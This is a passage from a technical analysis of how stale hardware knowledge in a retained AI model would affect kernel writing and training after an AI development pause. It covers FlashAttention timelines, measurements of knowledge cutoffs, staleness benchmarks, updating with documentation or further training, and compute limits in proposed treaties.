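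FlashAttention-4 therefore calculates 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, which underused circuits can evaluate by multiplying and adding. It also skips most of the rescaling that earlier versions used to keep numbers in range, and stores more intermediate results in tensor memory. It reaches up to 71% of the B200's peak. According to its authors' blog post, the first code came out about eight months before the March 2026 paper, which puts the release in about July 2025.

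| Chip | Announced | First deliveries | Kernel tuned for it | Lag from announcement | Lag from deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | March 2022 | About October 2022 | FlashAttention-3, July 2024 | 28 months | 21 months |
| B200 | March 2024 | About December 2024 | FlashAttention-4, first code, about July 2025 | 16 months | 7 months |
| B200 | March 2024 | About December 2024 | FlashAttention-4, paper, March 2026 | 24 months | 15 months |

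These lags are better evidence of how long the best public example took to appear than of how long users had to wait for fast attention. Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, had fast attention for the H100 before FlashAttention-3 appeared. On the B200, FlashAttention-4 was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as the cuDNN version it was compared with, and later cuDNN versions caught up by adopting many of its methods. The lags matter for judging human engineers as well as models.

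Developers also kept tuning Blackwell kernels long after FlashAttention-4. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, draft of September 2026) reports beating it by 7.3% on average across 24 tests. Nvidia was also still learning to use its own chip well two and a half years after announcing it. CUDA 13.4, from the same month as the draft, includes a new Blackwell version of a routine for calculating running totals. It uses up to 92% of the chip's memory bandwidth, compared with about 50% for an earlier version.

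### How much efficiency stale code loses

Code from before a chip's launch often still runs, but more slowly than the chip allows, so stale knowledge tends to reduce efficiency before it stops a project. An outdated kernel directly slows only the part of a training run that uses it. Suppose attention takes a fifth of the time in a run and the rest of the work uses up-to-date libraries. If the team has only a FlashAttention-2-style kernel, and attention takes 1.5 to 2 times as long, the whole run takes 10% to 20% longer, which adds 12 to 24 days to a four-month run. The one-fifth share is invented, and a real run has other sources of delay.

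The slowdown is greater if every kernel is out of date. A team without current libraries might also lose speed in plain matrix multiplication, which usually takes up more of a training run than attention does. A government with plenty of chips might still accept half speed throughout, but a covert project that can barely hide the chips it has might not.

An optimization for one generation can also become unnecessary in a later one. Calculating exponentials with a polynomial helps on the B200 because its exponential circuits are slow compared with its Tensor Cores. But Nvidia doubled the speed of those circuits in Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 update of the chip. Rubin's are twice as fast as the B200's for 32-bit numbers and four times as fast for 16-bit ones. In the tile example, Rubin would need about 512 cycles for the multiplications and 256 to 512 for the exponentials. A model that had learned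 FlashAttention-4 well might keep the polynomial on Rubin, where it could add work and save no time, but a quick test without it would show whether it still helps.

### Steps of unequal size

A model's hardware knowledge loses value in steps of different sizes as new generations arrive, rather than by a fixed share each year. The old attention kernel from Ampere still ran on Hopper, but at a third of the peak. The best attention kernel for Hopper stopped working on Blackwell. Blackwell's main instructions appear to carry over to Rubin. A model's kernel knowledge also doesn't necessarily become useless with each annual launch. Peake lists Nvidia launches in 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2027, but the 2025 launch was mainly a faster Blackwell.

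Counting Google's recent releases also overstates how much its TPUs have changed. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts four new TPU systems in a single year, but all four belong to the eighth generation. Google introduced the 8t and 8i in April 2026 and the 8tx and 8i Max on November 9. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the 8i Max puts two chips in one package, and the 8tx replaces the Arm processors that manage the TPUs with AMD ones. The AMD processors mainly affect software outside the kernels, so a model that knows the 8t should need to learn much less for the 8tx than for a ninth-generation chip.

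AMD's latest change is larger. The company launched the MI355X in June 2025. By July 2026 it was presenting the successor, the MI455X, which Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* still called upcoming. The MI455X has a new architecture, CDNA 5, and a newer type of memory, and AMD will sell it in racks of 72. A model trained in 2025 could have learned about the MI355X from its manuals and have no information about the MI455X's instructions.

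The timing of the knowledge cutoff can matter as much as the length of the pause. Nvidia announced no new data center architecture for almost two years after April 2022, but it announced one the month after February 2024. A model with an April 2022 cutoff would therefore have stayed current for longer, but its training data would have covered Hopper only through launch material. A model with a February 2024 cutoff would have had almost two years of Hopper manuals and code in its training data, but not FlashAttention-3. Most of the attention code it trained on would have been FlashAttention-2 and similar kernels, so it could easily have copied their methods when writing code for Hopper, even though its training data covered the chip.

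## Measuring how much a model loses after its knowledge cutoff

To judge how far behind a retained model is, an analyst needs to know when its knowledge stops and how much worse it does on later material. Developers publish a cutoff date, but a model's knowledge of a particular subject can stop years earlier. Researchers have measured the drop in performance in several ways, and their results range from almost no loss to near-total failure.

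### Cutoffs that developers state

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 knowledge cutoff for four of its current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an April 30, 2026 cutoff for that model. LLM Reference, a third-party catalog, dates OpenAI's announcement of the model to September 3, while AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a launch date of September 8. The table shows these cutoffs beside release dates.

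| Model | Stated cutoff | Released | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 to 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3 to 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4 to 5 |

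These models were already two to five months out of date when they came out. Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 the same cutoff as Fable 5.1, so a later release doesn't guarantee later knowledge. Nvidia launched Rubin in the same month as Fable 5's cutoff, so Fable 5's training data can include at most a few weeks of writing from after the launch. Nvidia's September 2026 version of CUDA came out after the cutoff of every model in the table.

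Anthropic also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff" beside the date the training data ends, which suggests that the two dates can differ. But they are identical in *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, and a single date for all subjects can't show whether a model knows chips as well as it knows the news.

### Finding the effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimate effective cutoffs from the probabilities a model assigns to text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity combines the probabilities that it gave to the actual tokens of a text, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, into one number:

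perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in five, its perplexity on that text is 5, and if the probability is one in fifty, the perplexity is 50. Researchers often describe perplexity as the model's "surprise" at a text, and it tends to be lower on text that resembles the training data. For example, if a country changes its prime minister and editors update its Wikipedia page, a model trained on the old page will usually have lower perplexity on the old version than on the new one.

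Cheng and colleagues collected about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, each in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they calculated a model's perplexity on the opening of every page, dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For three models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, the lowest point was March 2020, the month the Pile's creators copied Wikipedia. The RedPajama models, by contrast, had an effective cutoff in mid-2019, almost four years before the March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in their training data.

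To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues examined the public RedPajama training data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Most of this text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A new crawl picks up a lot of old material, including outdated copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites. Developers try to delete duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Deleting duplicates can even make a model's knowledge older. The Pile's creators deliberately included their 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and a model trained without the extra copies had an earlier effective cutoff. Larger models had the same effective cutoffs as smaller ones trained on the same data.

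For *New York Times* articles, the models' effective cutoffs matched the stated ones, because articles from different months are separate documents, not versions of the same one. This difference probably matters for hardware. The manual for a new chip is like a news article, since no earlier edition exists. PyTorch tutorials and kernel code are more like Wikipedia pages, with many old copies online. A retained model could therefore describe a chip and its specifications correctly, yet still write code in the style of several years before.

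Anyone with a retained model's weights can run this test, because the weights provide the probabilities. An analyst could replace Wikipedia with dated versions of Nvidia's programming guide or PyTorch's documentation. A hundred documents per month might be enough, since Cheng and colleagues got stable results with that many and erratic ones with 50. Checking the answer against the training data is harder. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) explains that the team could do this for OLMo, whose training data Ai2 publishes, but not for closed models.

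Asking the model about recent events is simpler but less reliable. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applies the perplexity method to five more models. It also reports an experiment in which OLMo 2 models answered questions about 18 recurring facts, and their answers did not clearly indicate a single year. Perplexity is also limited, because a model that is familiar with a manual may still be unable to write working code from it.

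### Losses on changed software

Software libraries are convenient for measuring that ability because every release has a version number and a date. A program uses a library through the library's application programming interface (API), the set of functions the program can call and the parameters each function accepts. When developers rename a function or add a parameter, a model trained on older code may call that function incorrectly.

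In 2024, VersiCode tested models on code for particular library versions. In 2025, leading commercial models solved 48% to 51% of the problems in GitChameleon 2.0, a set of 328 Python tasks that each require a specific library version. Such scores alone don't measure a loss, because the models might do no better on equally hard tasks for versions they know well.

Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) included that comparison in *LibEvoBench*. They tracked every public function in 29 versions of three Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They call a function stable if its parameters stayed the same in every version they covered, and evolving if developers added, removed or changed it. They tested 13 models on more than 120,000 questions. Some questions showed real code with a function call missing, some described a function and asked for its name, and some asked for a function's full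 list of parameters. In the main test, the models had no tools and could not reason before answering.

For their overall score, Cipollone and colleagues take the harmonic mean of a model's stable score *S* and evolving score *E*, which is low if either one is low. They subtract penalties for uneven results and for anachronisms, meaning answers that fit a different version of the library:

score = 2*SE*/(*S* + *E*) − ½ × (standard deviation of *E* across versions) − ½ × (rate of anachronisms)

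GPT-5.4 came first, with a stable score of 92.0 and an evolving score of 86.4, for a harmonic mean of about 89. Penalties of 2.0 and 1.0 points reduced its overall score to 86.0. Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.0, and the largest Qwen3.5 model, the best open-weight model in the test, scored 67.9. The overall score is useful for ranking models, but the results by version show more about staleness.

On PyTorch, the framework that most training code uses, GPT-5.1 scored 7.5 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones in the oldest release, and 24.8 points lower in the newest. For Sonnet 4.6, the gap grew from 5.6 to 11.5 points. Reasoning before answering raised the scores but hardly slowed this growth. The gap at the oldest release suggests that evolving functions are somewhat harder for other reasons, perhaps because programmers use them less. The growth in the gap, about 17 points for GPT-5.1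 and 6 for Sonnet 4.6, is therefore a better estimate of how much recent changes lower the scores.

Cipollone and colleagues lined up releases with each model's stated cutoff and found that scores on evolving functions began to fall before the cutoff. For models whose cutoff fell within the period covered, these scores fell by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 also did worse on newer releases, even though their cutoffs are later than every release in the test. Scores on stable functions hardly changed.

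Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the decline depends on how much code people had written for each version by the time of training. This fits a decline on both sides of the cutoff, because a release shortly before it has little code in the training data and a release after it has none. A retained model's knowledge would therefore start to weaken some time before its stated cutoff, which agrees with the evidence on effective cutoffs.

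When models made errors, they rarely named a real function that belonged only to other versions of the library. More often they named the wrong function from the right version or invented one. When they recalled parameters, usually 6% to 14% of their answers belonged to a different version. Cipollone and colleagues also note that a model may fall back on familiar functions that still work, so the program runs and no error message prompts anyone to check the documentation. Sonnet 4.6 never searched the web during their 16,444 PyTorch tasks, even though they gave it a search tool and the exact version number.

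The drop was larger in a study of Rust, a programming language with a new release about every six weeks. In *RustEvo²*, Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025) had an AI model turn 588 API changes into programming tasks with automatic tests. They tested five models without giving them any information about the changes. On the first try, the models passed 56.1% of the 204 tasks based on changes from before their cutoffs and 32.5% of the 220 tasks based on later changes, a relative drop of about two-fifths.

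The five cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to July 2024, and all the later tasks came from releases between September 2024 and January 2025. The two models with the oldest cutoffs lost 31 and 25 points, while the other three lost between 18 and 23. This roughly fits the idea that models with older cutoffs lose more, but five models that differ in many other ways are not enough to establish it.

These figures may also overstate the practical damage. Liang and colleagues designed their tests to tell new usage from old, so a program in an older style can fail even if it would do the job. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used an older method that still worked but was less safe than a new function for the same task. Rust had added the function in March 2024, a month before the model's cutoff.

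### Losses on unfamiliar chips

Models lose the most when the chip and the programming language change together. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining*, tested three models on writing kernels in CUDA for Nvidia's GPUs and in Huawei's own language, Ascend C, for its Ascend chips. The tasks came from KernelBench, a standard set of PyTorch operations. Level 1 contains single operations and Level 2 contains short combinations of them. The models saw a few examples first and had four attempts at each kernel. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which at least one attempt was correct.

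| Model | CUDA, Level 1 | Ascend C, Level 1 | CUDA, Level 2 | Ascend C, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 14 | 90 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 46 | 7 | 10 | 0 |

On Level 1, all three models kept 15% or 16% of their CUDA score after the change, although GPT-5.2's CUDA score had been about twice as high as the other two models' scores. On Level 2, GPT-5.2 went from solving nearly every problem to solving almost none.

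More attempts alone helped little. In a separate test with one example and 30 independent attempts per task, GPT-5.2 produced a correct Ascend C kernel for 19% of Level 1 tasks and 3% of Level 2 tasks. For nearly two-thirds of the Level 1 tasks, none of the 30 attempts compiled. With device feedback, GPT-5.2 fixed many of the compilation errors.

Models do much better when the chip changes but the language doesn't. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing 110 PyTorch operations in Triton for six hardware platforms: Nvidia's A100, three from the Chinese makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two anonymous platforms. The instructions included each platform's special constraints. With a single attempt and no feedback, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels for 39% of the operations on the A100 and for 37% to 46% on the other five platforms.

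Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives Opus 4.6 a cutoff of August 2025, more than five years after the A100's launch. The model did no better on that familiar chip than on chips with far less public code, presumably because Triton's compiler handles most of the details that differ. But correct kernels can still be slow. On one of the anonymous platforms, Opus 4.6's successful kernels ran at 0.19 times the speed of the platform's existing ones, compared with 0.90 times on the A100. The test can't show whether a poor Triton compiler or poor choices by the model caused this.

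Some systems that run and revise their own code adapted better than others. Using the model GLM-5.0, AutoKernel, an agent for writing kernels, was correct on 87% of the operations on Nvidia's A100 but only 25% on Iluvatar's chip. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 fell only from 92% to 83%. However, on every platform other than Nvidia's, it used 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens and took 1.7 to 2 times as long to complete the same 110 operations.

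Some of this extra work had little to do with the models' knowledge. Zang and colleagues found compilers that crashed, stopped responding or rejected ordinary code. Moore Threads' compiler, for example, repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers. On Iluvatar's chip, missing features or unsupported number types affected at least 10 of the 110 operations.

### Newness, scarcity and difficulty

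In these tests, models kept anywhere from none to all of the score they had on familiar targets. The range is so wide because the tests combine three difficulties in different proportions: the target may have appeared after the model's cutoff, public code for it may be scarce whatever its age, and the task may be harder even for a programmer or model that knows the target well.

GPT-5.2's drop from 92% to 14% is mostly evidence about the scarcity of public material on Ascend. Huawei engineers described the Ascend design in a 2021 paper, years before GPT-5.2 existed. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to rare public code, obscure documentation and unhelpful compiler messages. The Ascend tasks also required a complete software project for each operation, which may have made them harder. GPT-5.2 might still have scored about 14% if OpenAI had trained it on data up to the day of the test.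 The test includes no updated model, so it can't measure staleness delay.

The result is still relevant to a pause because a retained model faced with a new chip with its own new language would have even fewer examples to draw on than GPT-5.2 had for Ascend C. A score near zero on the first few attempts is therefore plausible. The Ascend result is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary Nvidia successor, because CUDA would remain and Blackwell's main matrix instructions appear to carry over to Rubin.

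Task difficulty probably affects the Rust results. If the models had failed the later tasks only because they didn't know about the changes, describing the changes to them should have narrowed the gap, but the gap widened slightly, from 23.6 to 29.5 points. Liang and colleagues suggest that models use such descriptions better when they already know the API from training. The later tasks may also have been harder, and the study's results can't separate these explanations.

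*LibEvoBench* separates the causes best, because its stable and evolving functions come from the same releases. It still can't separate the effect of newness from the effect of scarce examples, since the newest versions also have the least code. The two nearly always occur together in ordinary times, but they might not during a pause. If little were published about frontier training on the new chips, even a fully updated model would have few examples to learn from. The staleness delay would then be smaller than these tests suggest, although the work would be harder for everyone.

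### A cleaner test

A cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in the date of their training data. Both would write the same kernels for an old chip and a new one, in the same language and with the same instructions. The loss from outdated knowledge would be the older model's drop in performance from the old chip to the new one, minus the updated model's drop.

Suppose the old model succeeds on 80% of tasks on the old chip and 40% on the new one, while the updated model succeeds on 82% and 65%. The old model's score drops by 40 points and the updated model's by 17, so stale knowledge accounts for the 23-point difference. The other 17 points come from scarce examples, harder tasks or a bad compiler, which updating the model would not fix. The test should measure speed as well as correctness.

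Nobody sells a matched pair of this kind, but researchers could make one by training two copies of an open model such as OLMo and removing everything about one chip generation from one copy's training data. They would have to catch stray mentions of those chips, and models small enough to train twice may be too weak at writing kernels to show a difference.

Researchers could run a rougher version with existing products. Nvidia launched Rubin between the cutoffs of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, so they could measure how much each model's performance drops from Blackwell to Rubin. Subtracting one drop from the other would remove some, but not all, of the effect of Fable 5.1's greater general skill. The result would probably understate the loss, because Fable 5.1's training data contains at most about six months of public code written after Rubin's launch.

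Testing over a longer gap would also better match the conditions of a pause. In the Rust study, the longest interval between a model's cutoff and a release was about 15 months, while Plan A's halt would last five years. Anthropic says it will not retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027. By then, the model's knowledge will be more than a year old, and researchers could compare it with a current model on chips released in the meantime.

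## Bringing a retained model up to date with documents or further training

Most tests of how a model handles changes after its training cutoff give it little or no information about those changes. But a team restarting after a pause would give its retained model every manual and code sample it could find. The team could supply these as documents for the model to read while it works, or train the model further on them. Neither method needs a new frontier training run.

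The simpler way is to put the material in the model's context, the text that the model processes before it answers. The team pastes in the new chip's manual and a few working kernels, then asks for another kernel. The weights stay the same, so the team has to supply the material again in every new session. The context also has a maximum length. A 500-page manual with 200,000 words is about 270,000 tokens, so a context of a million tokens would hold three such manuals, but not a chip maker's whole library. For larger collections, developers use retrieval, in which a search program finds the passages most relevant to each request and adds only those to the context.

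The other way is to train the model further on the new text, which changes its weights. The new information is then available in every session and takes up no space in the context. But the team needs enough chips to hold the model during training and staff who can run the job.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026), a paper on teaching models new skills, lists weaknesses of both methods. Examples in the context adapt a model less well than training a small number of added weights does, and models use only part of a long context effectively. Further training risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as the new text changes its weights.

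### What documentation adds

In *JAXBench*, Tschand, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how much documentation helps a model write Pallas kernels for Google's TPUs. They asked Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, to rewrite 50 operations as Pallas kernels for a single TPU v6e chip. For each operation, the model made 18 separate series of eight attempts, with device feedback after each attempt. They then repeated the procedure, changing only the prompts, which now began with a summary of the hardware, a reference for the relevant functions, some code examples and a list of rules.

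| Result | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a correct kernel | 5.8% | 37.3% |
| Operations with at least one correct kernel | 32 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Operations with a kernel faster than the compiler's code | 18% | 32% |
| Average speed relative to the compiler's code | 1.18 times | 1.28 times |

Documentation helped so much because the error messages left out the rules the model was breaking. On this chip, for example, the sides of a block of data must be divisible by 8 and 128. Without documentation, 93.8% of attempts failed during compilation or the first run, mostly because the model invented functions or misused real ones. With documentation, 59.8% still failed at one of these stages.

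Preparing the documentation took little human work. Autocomp, an open-source program that uses a language model to optimize kernels, condensed the documentation from Google's public web pages, and a language model chose the parts relevant to each operation. A team could probably have its retained model prepare documentation for a new chip in the same way.

But the correct kernels were often slow. Experts had already tuned kernels for eight of the operations, and these averaged 2.08 times the speed of the compiler's code. Gemini 3 Flash with documentation averaged 1.34 times. For FlashAttention, the experts' kernel was almost four times as fast as the compiler's code, while the model's best attempt was less than half as fast.

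Tschand and colleagues conclude that documentation matters more than model size, which holds for correctness but is less clear for speed. On five operations, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2.43 times the compiler's speed without documentation, while Gemini 3 Flash reached only 1.59 times with it. Documentation made each model's kernels about 50% faster. Five operations are too few for a firm conclusion, but a stronger model seems to benefit from documentation at least as much as a weaker one.

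Pallas is older than Gemini 3 Flash, so *JAXBench* shows how well documentation makes up for scarce examples, not for a chip generation that the model missed. The Rust study by Liang and colleagues is closer to the second case because it tested functions released after the models' cutoffs, and its gain was smaller. Retrieval raised success on those functions by 13.5%. Even if that means 13.5 percentage points, up from 32.5% without help, the models would still have failed more than half of those tasks. Newer models might make better use of the same passages.

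### Old usage despite new documentation

A model can also have the right page in its context and still write code in the old way. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, using 11 models and 270 changes to Python libraries, including NumPy, JAX and PyTorch. The changes came from releases after December 2023, and the models had earlier cutoffs. Developers had withdrawn a function and recommended another in 45 cases, modified a function in 128, and added one in 97.

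Each model had to write a short program that used the changed function. One version of the test gave it only a brief description of the change, and another added the full documentation. A separate model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each program used the new interface, even if incorrectly. Ashik and colleagues then ran the programs that did, using the library version that introduced the change.

With only the description, 75% of programs tried the new interface, and 43% of those ran. With the documentation, the figures rose to 93% and 66%. The table shows the share of programs that both used the new interface and ran.

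| What the model received | All 11 models | GPT-4o mini, the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Brief description of the change | 34% | 57% |
| Description and full documentation | 58% | 72% |
| The same, with instructions to reason first and check the code afterwards | 67% | 80% |

Giving the model documentation helped most, and most of the further gain came from asking it to check its finished code against that documentation. Asking it only to reason before writing made little difference. Larger models tried the new interface more often, but their programs weren't consistently more likely to run.

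A model can favor an older function even when it has documentation for a newer one. For example, NumPy 2.0 added a function called `unique_values`. GPT-4o mini had the function's documentation and instructions to check the result, but it called the older function `unique` and used `unique_values` only as a variable name.

Models had the most trouble with modified functions. With full documentation, 58% of the programs that tried a modified function ran, compared with 64% for new functions and 77% for recommended replacements. Documentation lowered GPT-4o mini's share of runnable programs on modified functions from 78% to 70%. If a new chip keeps most of the old instructions but changes some of their parameters, a retained model may therefore make more mistakes with the changed instructions than with new ones.

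Ashik and colleagues conclude that models struggle to override stale knowledge, but their count of failures suggests a narrower problem. Even with every remedy, 976 of the 2,970 programs failed, but the model ignored the update, used the old function or mixed old and new in only about 138 of these, less than 5% of all attempts. In most of the other failures, the program used the new interface but didn't run, and nearly half of those had errors unrelated to the update, such as bad syntax.

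Much of the failure rate therefore reflects the models' weak programming ability. Five of the 11 models have seven billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest dates from 2024. A frontier model retained in late 2026 would make far fewer basic errors and would probably follow documentation better. But Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, still misused Pallas in most attempts even when given the documentation.

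### A model from before computers

The most extreme test of learning from context uses a model with no knowledge of computers. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a model of the same design on web text, using the same amount of computation.

Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, to test whether such a model could learn to program from examples. They tested pairs of historical and modern models of several sizes, placing a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context. Each model had 100 tries at every problem, and they counted the problems it solved at least once.

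The historical models did far worse than the modern ones. Their correct answers were all one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small edits of an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Scores rose slowly but steadily as Levine and colleagues used more computation for training. The modern models were weak programmers too, since the scale of the chart comparing the two groups ends at 25%.

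This is weak evidence about a frontier model that has missed a few generations of chips. Training talkie took about 2 × 10^22 operations by the usual estimate, roughly a 200th of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Its training text was also poor, because software had transcribed it from scanned pages. In controlled tests, models trained on such raw transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A handful of random functions also helps much less than a manual would.

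More importantly, talkie had to learn what a program is, whereas a retained model would already have seen millions of kernels and would need to learn only what had changed. Larger historical models would make a better test, but the supply of old text limits their size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

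### What further training costs

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. To make a prediction, the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations per token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula leaves out part of the cost of attention, which becomes significant for very long texts.

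Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on a billion tokens of new text takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 operations. A billion tokens is about 3,700 manuals of 500 pages each. Processing one manual in the context takes about 5.4 × 10^16 operations, since the model only has to read it. The whole update takes as much computation as reading one manual about 11,000 times, and a large group of AI agents could do that much reading in the normal course of a project.

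The computation required is also small compared with the limits in proposed agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four limit training computation: the one by Scher and colleagues and those led by Al Ramiah, Miotti and Aguirre.

| Proposal | Approval, monitoring or registration above | Ban above | 6 × 10^20 as a share of the lowest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
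| Scher and colleagues, for training an existing model further | 10^22 | 10^23 | 6% |
| Al Ramiah | No level given | 10^25 | 0.006% |
| Miotti | 10^25 | 10^27 | 0.006% |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 0.006%, not counting the original training |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues classes any further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training, and it bans post-training above 10^23 operations, a tenth of the limit for new models. A model with 100 billion active parameters could train on about 17 billion tokens before anyone had to approve or monitor the run, and on about 170 billion before reaching the ban. The treaty's definition of methods for creating frontier models leaves out prompting because prompting doesn't change the weights, so putting a manual in the context would not count as such a method.

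Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead adds the computation for further training, and for preparing the data, to the computation used for the original model. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This is already above the registration threshold, so even a tiny update to such a model would probably have to be registered. If the original training had taken 10^27 operations, the rule would not allow any update.

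Memory may be a tighter constraint than computation for someone working in secret. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the speed they assume, those chips could perform 6 × 10^20 operations in about ten and a half hours, but the chips have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,600 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters in total. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token may store several times that many. The owner could use much less memory by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones, or could move some data to slower storage and accept slower training.

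### Forgetting and usable skill

*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it already had, the main risk when developers train a finished model on new text. The common remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing some of the original training text with the new. The survey reports that this simple method often works well. Somebody who has only a model's weights may lack its original training data, but could use public web text from the same years instead. With nine tokens of old text for every new one, the update above would take 6 × 10^21 operations, still below the monitoring level in Scher and colleagues' treaty.

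Recent evidence suggests that forgetting is manageable. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six models further on text from after their cutoffs, and five became better at answering questions about the period before their cutoffs. The quality of the new text had the most influence on whether an update was worth its cost. Newer web text repeats much of what older text contains, which probably protected the models' earlier knowledge. Chip manuals alone would offer less protection, so rehearsal would matter more. A larger model may also forget less, since *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) lists larger models and rehearsal among the ways developers limit forgetting.

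A second difficulty is that a manual may give an important rule only once, which is often too little for a model to learn it reliably. *Continually self-improving AI* addresses this with synthetic text, in which a model restates the contents of a small collection in many forms. A team with 100 manuals, totaling 27 million tokens, could produce a billion tokens by having the retained model write about 37 versions of each. Writing them would take roughly 2 × 10^20 operations, a third as many as training on them. The risk is that the model misreads a rule, repeats the mistake in dozens of versions, and is then trained on it.

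Answering questions about a chip is also easier than programming it. The clearest evidence that further training can create a practical skill comes from talkie. In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer named ricdomolm trained the 1930 model on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems, and gave its modern twin the same training. The 1930 model then solved 4.5% of 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, and the twin solved 5.8%. Results varied enough between runs that this gap could be chance.

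A model that could write only one-line programs from examples in its context thus learned to fix a few real bugs, and nearly caught up with a twin trained on the modern web. The training also took little compute. If each of the eight chips processed one full-length sequence per step, it covered about a billion tokens, 0.4% as many as in talkie's original training. But both scores are very low, so the test is weak evidence about the harder work that frontier models do.

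The kind of text matters as well. The 1930 model learned from records of an agent reading code, editing it and running tests. A manual for a new chip contains few such records, and somebody has to program the chip to produce them. Tschand and colleagues suggest training models on collected Pallas code and the results of running it, but they did not try this. Researchers could compare the two methods directly by giving one copy of an open-weight model a new chip's manuals in its context, training another copy on the same manuals, and asking both to write the same kernels. Until somebody does this, there is better evidence for putting documents in the context than for further training, at least for work on accelerators.

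### Getting the documents

Both methods require access to the documents. Tschand and colleagues took theirs from public web pages. If Google had kept those pages private, Gemini 3 Flash would have had to work under the conditions in the first column of the *JAXBench* table, where 5.8% of attempts were correct instead of 37.3%. For a model that is weak on a particular chip, withholding the manual could therefore matter more than the date of its knowledge cutoff.

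Chip makers already share some documents only with customers who sign confidentiality agreements, and a treaty could require them to do so for all new AI chips. But a manual would be hard to keep secret if the chips were in wide legal use. Under a deal like Plan A, thousands of engineers at licensed data centers would need the manuals to run existing models efficiently, and one leaked copy would be enough for a covert team. A team that got the chips would probably also get a compiler and libraries, whose files list the available functions even if they don't explain them well.

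A treaty could more easily suppress documents about large training runs. Scher and colleagues count strategies for splitting work among chips as methods for creating frontier models, along with training algorithms and data preparation. Their treaty could allow a new chip's instruction manual to circulate while banning new research on training a frontier model across thousands of those chips.

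## Letting a model learn an unfamiliar chip by testing on it

Even a good manual leaves things out, and a model can misread the rest. A team that has the new chip, or a simulator of it, can let the model find its mistakes by running code. The test in which GPT-5.2 fell from 92% on CUDA to 14% on Ascend C allowed only four attempts per kernel. In September 2026, a group of AI agents spent 12 days testing code on a chip they probably knew little about, and their kernels came close to the limit set by the chip's memory.

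### The test-and-revise loop

Systems of this kind differ in detail, but most repeat the same steps for each kernel:

1. The agent reads the specification, which describes the chip's instructions, memory and rules.
2. It writes a kernel.
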